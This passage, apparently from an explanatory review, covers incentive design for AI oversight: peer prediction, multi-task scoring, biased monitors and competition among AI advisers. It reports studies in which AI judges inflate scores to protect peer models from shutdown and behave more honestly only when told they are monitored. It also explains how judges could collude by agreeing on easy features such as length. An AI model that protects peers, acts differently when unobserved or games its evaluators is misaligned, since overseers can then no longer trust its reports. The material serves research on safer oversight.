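| Explanation | AI agent faces shutdown | Person faces dismissal | Ordinary software faces removal | Realistic records, no personal story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care for AI models in particular | Inflation | Little or none | None | Inflation for AI agents |
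| Reluctance to cause harm | Inflation | Inflation | Little or none | Inflation for agents and people |
| Imitation of stories | Inflation, especially for a friend | The same | Little | Much less |
| Artefact of the scenario | Inflation | Possible | Possible | Little or none |

So far the evidence is mainly for the first two columns, and there it fits every explanation except a special concern for AI. The follow-up by Potter and colleagues includes changes that could help fill in the last column, such as naming the model's real developer and replacing the trust games with small talk about travel and astronomy. Several causes could also act together, and the small shifts that Gupta and colleagues measured may have a different cause from the inflated scores for a named peer.

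### Leniency that nobody rewarded

Neither experiment rewarded the judge for leniency, so the cause lies outside the rewards, as in the small game when the judge gains nothing by being lenient. The cause may be a habit or preference from earlier training, and a principal who changes only the current task's rewards would leave it in place.

If the judge values the other model's survival, the reward for honest reporting must outweigh that value, as it must for any overseer that shares the model's goals. Making the penalty shutdown instead of retraining would therefore require a larger reward. The principal can choose the reward and the penalty but may not know how much the judge values the other model's survival. A reward that exists only as a sentence in the prompt may also matter little to the judge.

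Threatening the judge has a different weakness because its leniency can return when it believes nobody is monitoring it. In one of the Berkeley tasks, the researchers told the judge either that the company would review its decisions and retrain or replace inaccurate evaluators, or that nobody was monitoring it. Some models evaluated more honestly only under the threat. The two versions differed in both monitoring and penalty, so we can't tell which mattered.

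Further training might work better because it can change the judge's weights. A developer could show the judge the same work under different stakes and reward it for matching the gold label each time. But training can also change the form of the problem. *Peer-Preservation in LLMs* measured four kinds of peer-preservation at three stages of training for OLMo-3-7B, a small open model. Their combined rate barely changed, at 16.3, 17.5 and 15.1 points, but the gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour rose from 0.7 to 5.0. That training did not specifically target peer-preservation, so the result is only a reason to measure more than the behaviour being trained away.

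Keeping the consequences from the judge is simpler. The judge can score the work against a standard while an ordinary program applies the threshold and decides what happens next. The judge would also need to be kept from files that explain the threshold, since the agents at the fictional company learned about it from such files. A capable judge may still guess that safety scores affect a model's future. A developer can test whether the stakes affect the verdicts by planting known faults in the work and having the judge score it with no added text, with a neutral sentence, with a threat to the model, and with a promise to retire high scorers. If the verdicts change with the stakes but not with the neutral sentence, the stakes are influencing the judge.

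## How can honest reports be rewarded when nobody holds the answer?

For much of the work that principals would like AI to check, such as research plans, nobody has an answer to compare the overseer's report with. Economists faced the same problem with surveys and product reviews, where a website can't check whether a diner disliked the soup. In 2005 Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser proposed **peer prediction**, which scores each report by how well it helps predict others' reports.

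*Putting Peer Prediction Under the Micro(economic)scope and Making Truth-telling Focal* (Kong, Schoenebeck and Ligett, 2016) compares peer prediction to a bet on another person's report. A diner who reports bad soup is in effect betting that other diners will complain more than usual. The simpler scheme of paying people whenever they agree can reward false reports, because a diner who had bad soup at a popular restaurant may still expect most people to praise it, and would then earn more by praising it too.

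### A bug that only one reviewer finds

Bergemann and colleagues give an abstract example with two agents that fits two AI reviewers checking the same program. Half of all programs are sound, and in these neither reviewer finds anything. The other half contain a bug that exactly one reviewer finds, and each reviewer is equally likely to find it. Both reviewers would rather approve every program, but the principal wants both to approve the sound programs and both to reject the rest.

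A reviewer that finds a bug knows that the other has found nothing. A reviewer that finds nothing is less sure. The program is sound with probability 2/3, in which case the other has found nothing too, and otherwise the other has found the bug. The principal knows all this, so it can convert each report into a forecast of the other report and score the forecast:

score = 2 × (probability given to what the peer reported) − (sum of the squared probabilities)

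A report of "nothing found" implies probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, whose squares add up to 5/9. If the peer also reports nothing, the score is 4/3 − 5/9 = 7/9. The other scores follow in the same way:

| Reviewer's report | Peer reports nothing | Peer reports a bug |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing found | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Bug found | 1 | −1 |

If the peer is honest, a reviewer that found nothing averages 5/9 for saying so and 1/3 for inventing a bug, while one that found a bug gets 1 for reporting it and 7/9 for hiding it. Honesty earns 2/9 more in both cases. A reward for agreement would fail here, because a reviewer that found a bug would hide it to match its peer.

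The reviewers still prefer to approve everything, so the rest of the reward cancels that preference and adds an unlimited penalty for departing from the joint decision. If a reviewer could also gain *M* by lying, the principal multiplies the scores by at least *M*/(2/9), or 4.5*M*. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for AI need not cost money and have no upper limit, though training algorithms that rescale rewards can undo the multiplication.

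The method also works only if the reviewer's findings change what it expects its peer to report. If a reviewer had the same expectations whether or not it found a bug, its two possible reports would imply the same forecast and earn the same score. And the principal must know those expectations in advance, which is difficult when the reviewers are language models reading unfamiliar work.

### A small model as the forecaster

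Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, get the forecasts from another language model, which they call the expert. Several participant models answer the same question. The expert then estimates how likely one participant, the target, was to write its answer, first without seeing anyone else's answer and then after reading the answer of another participant, the source. The source earns the difference:

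score = log(probability after reading the source) − log(probability before)

The source scores about 1.39 if its answer raises the probability from 0.01 to 0.04, and about −0.69 if its answer lowers the probability to 0.005. Each participant takes each role in turn. The expert also sees how the source and target answered three earlier questions, so it can learn how their answers relate. For training, the researchers pair the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each question and shift the model toward the higher-scoring one.

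To test this, they first trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs ranked by peer prediction, which recovered most of the lost accuracy even though the expert had only 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the participants' size. Training on the verdicts of an ordinary AI judge recovered less, even when the judge had 7 billion parameters. The questions came from a set of about 37,000, and the researchers used the true answers only to measure accuracy.

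In tests without training, peer prediction often worked better when the expert was much weaker than the participants. It still worked when the participants were over 100 times larger than the expert, whereas ordinary judges did worse than chance at telling honest from deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Qiu and colleagues compare the expert to a juror. A weak juror relies on a witness more than a capable juror, who can work out most of the answer alone. A false statement therefore does more damage to the weak juror's forecast and reduces the witness's reward more.

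The size gap doesn't explain all the results. Each expert compared two copies of a model, one honest and one deceptive. A 360-million-parameter expert scored the honest copy of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model higher on 80% of questions. A 3-billion-parameter Qwen expert scored the honest copy of the 7-billion-parameter version higher on only 44%, which is worse than guessing. The 7-billion-parameter expert scored the honest copy of a much smaller model higher on 75%. A principal would have to test several experts on questions with known answers before trusting one on the rest.

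How well average scores tracked accuracy also depended on the subject. The correlation was 0.80 in mathematics and 0.82 in biology, but only 0.02 in the humanities. In general knowledge it was −0.56, meaning that higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. The method may therefore work worst in the subjects where a principal is least likely to have an answer key.

### Agreeing without looking

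Peer prediction makes honesty an equilibrium, but not the only one. Suppose the two code reviewers stop reading the programs and each reports "nothing found" at random five times in six. Each then averages 2/3, the same as if both were honest, and neither can gain by changing strategy alone. If reading takes any effort, they are better off not reading. The principal's decisions would then be right only half the time. Bergemann and colleagues leave ruling out every such equilibrium to future work.

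This is the standard objection to peer prediction, and Kong and colleagues note that in the original version honesty typically isn't even the equilibrium that pays the most. They cite an experiment in which online workers told the truth less often under peer prediction payments than when paid a flat fee. The task took almost no effort and nobody had told the workers that honesty was an equilibrium, so the result may not carry over to other settings. Learning can make the problem worse. *Peer Prediction with More Signals than Reports* (2025) shows that agents rewarded for simple agreement when deciding whether work is good enough tend to drift toward giving everything the same verdict.

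One approach, which Kong and colleagues take for yes-or-no reports, is to choose a scoring formula that rewards honesty most. A more widely used approach compares reports across several tasks. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, build on an earlier scheme that awards 1 point when two agents agree on the same task and deducts 1 when one agent's report on a second task matches the other's report on a third. Agents that pass everything always agree on the shared task, but their reports on the other two tasks also match, so they score zero. *Peer Prediction for Learning Agents* (2022) confirms that uninformative reporting is still an equilibrium under this scheme, but earns zero points.

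That deals with agents that ignore the work completely. It doesn't deal with agents that look at the wrong thing. Suppose half of all essays are good, and two judges that read carefully are each right 80% of the time, with unrelated errors. They agree on 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of essays. They could instead pass the longer half and fail the rest, without reading any of them:

| How both judges decide | Agreement on the same essay | Agreement across different essays | Average score |
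|---|---|---|---|
| Read carefully | 68% | 50% | 0.18 |
| Pass everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Pass the longer half | 100% | 50% | 0.50 |

Judging work by its length earns almost three times as much reward as reading it. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) proves that this problem is general. If agents can all observe some feature of the work with little effort, no scheme that relies only on their reports can guarantee that honest reporting earns the most, unless its designer knows in advance how the useful information is distributed. Without that knowledge, the scheme can't distinguish agreement about quality from agreement about length.

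The guarantee that Qiu and colleagues prove has the same problem. They show that honesty is the highest-scoring equilibrium when all the models share the same expectations, and approximately an equilibrium when expectations differ but the pool of models is large and varied. Both results assume each model has one private answer, which it either reports or distorts. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses a different score for a panel of AI judges, which also gives no reward for constant verdicts. With the figures in the table, though, it would also give a higher reward for judging by length. The paper's other safeguard keeps each judge close to a starting policy, which helps if that policy was honest.

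Language models have many such features to agree on. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, tested several ways of getting true answers out of a model without labels. On statements by politicians, most methods sorted the statements by political leaning even when the prompt asked which were factually correct. These methods fail for the same reason as peer prediction, because nothing in them distinguishes truth from other features that are consistent and easy to detect.

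Models may also agree on a mistake without trying to coordinate. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A shared misconception makes one model's answers easy to predict from another's, so a peer score could reward it.

In Qiu and colleagues' own tests, whether honest models outscored deceptive ones depended on how many were deceptive. With four participants and a 7-billion-parameter expert, the honest models scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but the deceptive ones scored higher when there were two or three. With a 360-million-parameter expert, the honest models still scored higher when two were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were. The deceptive models were following instructions rather than trying to raise their scores, so these tests don't show how well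 the method would work if models learned to coordinate.

*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) describes a failure of the Bayesian Truth Serum during training. This method asks each respondent for an answer and a forecast of everyone's answers, then rewards answers that are more common than forecast. In one group, all the answers had converged on a single option while the forecasts were still spread out. That option was therefore more common than forecast, and the group received a large reward when it should have received none.

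Gao and colleagues recommend checking a few reports against a trusted source and paying a constant amount for the rest. If the principal checks 10% of the essays and pays only when a checked verdict matches the true one, a careful judge earns the payment on 8% of all essays and a judge that goes by length earns it on 5%, whatever the other judges do. Honesty is then a dominant strategy rather than one equilibrium among several. They prove that this takes fewer trusted checks than adding checks to the peer prediction schemes they examined. But like any recheck, it requires someone who can find the right answer for the sampled cases, and there may be no such person for the hardest questions.

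### How much power should a biased monitor have?

A monitor watching a more capable agent often has no peer whose reports can be compared with its own. The principal can still decide what the monitor may do with its knowledge. Bergemann and colleagues ask how much power to give a biased monitor.

Their model fits an AI agent that sets the temperature of a cold store. The right setting depends on the contents. It is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10 degrees, and only the agent can work it out. The agent may be unbiased or may prefer the store 3 degrees too warm. A monitor can't tell the right temperature but knows the agent's bias exactly, perhaps from reading its reasoning. The monitor itself prefers the store 1 degree too warm. Each party's loss is the square of the distance from its preferred temperature. (On Bergemann and colleagues' scale, where the whole range is 1, the biases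 are 0.3 and 0.1.)

The principal can give the monitor one of three powers:

- **Approve or reject.** If the monitor rejects the agent, the store stays at 5 degrees.
- **Limit actions.** The monitor decides which temperatures the agent may choose.
- **Set rewards.** The monitor decides how many points the agent gains or loses for each temperature.

With the first power, the monitor approves even a biased agent, because a store 3 degrees too warm is only 2 degrees warmer than the monitor wants. The principal's loss is then 9, slightly more than its average loss of 8.33 if the store were fixed at 5 degrees.

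With the second, the monitor stops the biased agent from going above 9 degrees, which helps the principal. But it also stops an unbiased agent from going below 2 degrees, because it finds that agent's settings too cold. With the third, the monitor gets exactly the temperature it prefers. It deducts 4 points per degree from a biased agent or adds 2 points per degree for an unbiased one, and either agent runs the store 1 degree too warm.

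| Monitor's power | Principal's loss, unbiased agent | Principal's loss, biased agent | Average if 5% of agents are biased | Average if 10% are | Average if 20% are |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve or reject | 0 | 9.00 | **0.45** | 0.90 | 1.80 |
| Limit actions | 0.27 | 6.33 | 0.57 | **0.87** | 1.48 |
| Set rewards | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | **1.00** |

Approval is best for the principal when fewer than 1 in 11 agents (about 9%) are biased. Limits are best when the share is between that and about 12%, and reward-setting is best when it is higher.

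More power never hurts the monitor, since it could use the wider power to do what the narrower one allowed. But more power can hurt the principal, because the monitor uses it both to correct the agent's bias and to impose its own. When nearly all agents are unbiased, there is little to correct, so the monitor mostly uses the power to impose its own preferences. Which power is best for the principal depends just as much on how biased the monitor is. If 5% of agents are biased, reward-setting is best when the monitor's bias is below about 0.6 degrees, limits are best from there up to about 0.8 degrees, and approval is best beyond that.

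Bergemann and colleagues compare the three powers to existing practice. Some safety systems let a trusted monitor reject an agent's output and use a safer model instead. Others restrict which tools an agent may use. In DeepMind's debate training, one model's criticism helped determine another's reward. The comparison is loose because a developer rarely has a numerical value for any of these biases, but it gives a reason not to let a monitor shape an agent's rewards just because the monitor is good at spotting the agent's faults.

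### A menu that makes the monitor truthful

The principal can do even better by writing a menu of rewards in advance and letting the monitor only choose from it. Suppose the agent's bias could be anything from 0 to 3 degrees, and the menu has an entry for each possible value. The entry for 3 degrees deducts 6 points per degree, which exactly cancels that bias, so the agent chooses the right temperature.

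A monitor that prefers the store 1 degree too warm has an incentive to pick the entry for 2 degrees instead, which deducts only 4 points per degree and leads the agent to set the store 1 degree too warm. To prevent this, every entry also allows two absurd settings, such as 18 degrees and −8 degrees, and forbids all other settings outside the normal range. The principal sets the rewards for these two settings so that the agent chooses 18 only when it would otherwise aim above 10, and −8 only when it would otherwise aim below 0.

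If the monitor picks the correct entry, the agent aims for the right temperature, which is never outside the range, so it never uses the absurd settings. If the monitor understates the bias by 1 degree, the agent aims 1 degree too high. Whenever the right temperature is above 9, which happens 10% of the time, the agent chooses 18. The monitor gets its favourite temperature in the other 90% of cases, but its average loss is 5.6, compared with 1 for telling the truth. Overstating the bias has a similar effect at the cold end. The monitor therefore does best by telling the truth, and the principal loses nothing.

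Bergemann and colleagues prove that this works even if the principal knows only a limit on the monitor's bias. The upper absurd setting has to be above about 15.6 degrees if the limit is 1 degree, and above 21 if the limit is 3. If the principal uses 18 and the monitor's bias is more than about 1.8 degrees, small lies become worthwhile again, and the agent will sometimes heat the store to 18 degrees.

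The assumption that the monitor knows the agent's bias exactly is harder to meet. If an honest monitor mistakes a bias of 3 degrees for 2, the agent chooses 18 degrees in a tenth of cases, and the principal's average loss is 8.1, nearly as bad as leaving the store at 5 degrees. Even with an error of a fifth of a degree, the principal loses about 1.35, more than the 1 it would lose by letting an accurate monitor set the rewards freely. The absurd settings punish honest mistakes in the same way as lies. Reading an agent's reasoning is unlikely to reveal its bias to within a fifth of a degree.

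The principal must also know the form of everyone's preferences. If the agent cared twice as much about the temperature as the principal assumed, deducting 6 points per degree would cancel only half of a 3-degree bias. A monitor that didn't mind an occasional disaster, or that the agent could bribe, would have less reason to tell the truth. And some rewards have to be extreme. Software can block a forbidden temperature, which has the same effect as an unlimited penalty, but the two absurd settings must stay available for the threat to work. Few principals would allow such settings in a cold store full of food, let alone allow their equivalent for an agent with access to a company's servers.

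### Setting biased agents against each other

Competition between agents can sometimes replace a monitor. In another of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, two agents face the same decision, and the principal knows how their biases are related but not how large they are. Suppose each agent chooses a temperature, and one wants it too warm by exactly as much as the other wants it too cold. The principal can make each agent's reward depend on the difference between their choices. That difference shows how large the biases are, and the reward formula uses it to cancel them. With biases of 3 degrees in opposite directions, one version of the formula leaves each agent's choice 0.3 degrees from the right temperature, and the principal can adjust the formula to make the error even smaller.

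If both agents were instead 3 degrees too warm, the difference between them would be zero, so the same formula would leave both 3 degrees too warm. Bergemann and colleagues regard the case where the principal doesn't know how the biases are related as an open problem.

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) studies a market of AI advisers and requires less precise knowledge. In its example, a doctor consults medical models from several drug companies. Each model favours good treatment but also its own company's drugs. No single model's goals come close to the doctor's, but some weighted average of them does, because the commercial preferences cancel out. The paper proves that when this condition holds and the doctor tests all the models before signing up with the most useful one, competition for the contract leaves the doctor, at equilibrium, about as well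 off as with a perfectly aligned adviser.

To check how plausible the condition is, they had a language model rate 1,000 ethical scenarios under one prompt, which stood in for the person, and under up to 100 rewordings of it, which stood in for imperfect AI systems. A weighted mix of the ratings from the reworded prompts matched the original ratings much better than those from any single rewording did. But rewording a prompt tends to produce errors in different directions, which a mix can cancel out. If every company's model favoured expensive drugs, no mix of them would remove that preference, and the doctor could not avoid it by switching to another company's model.
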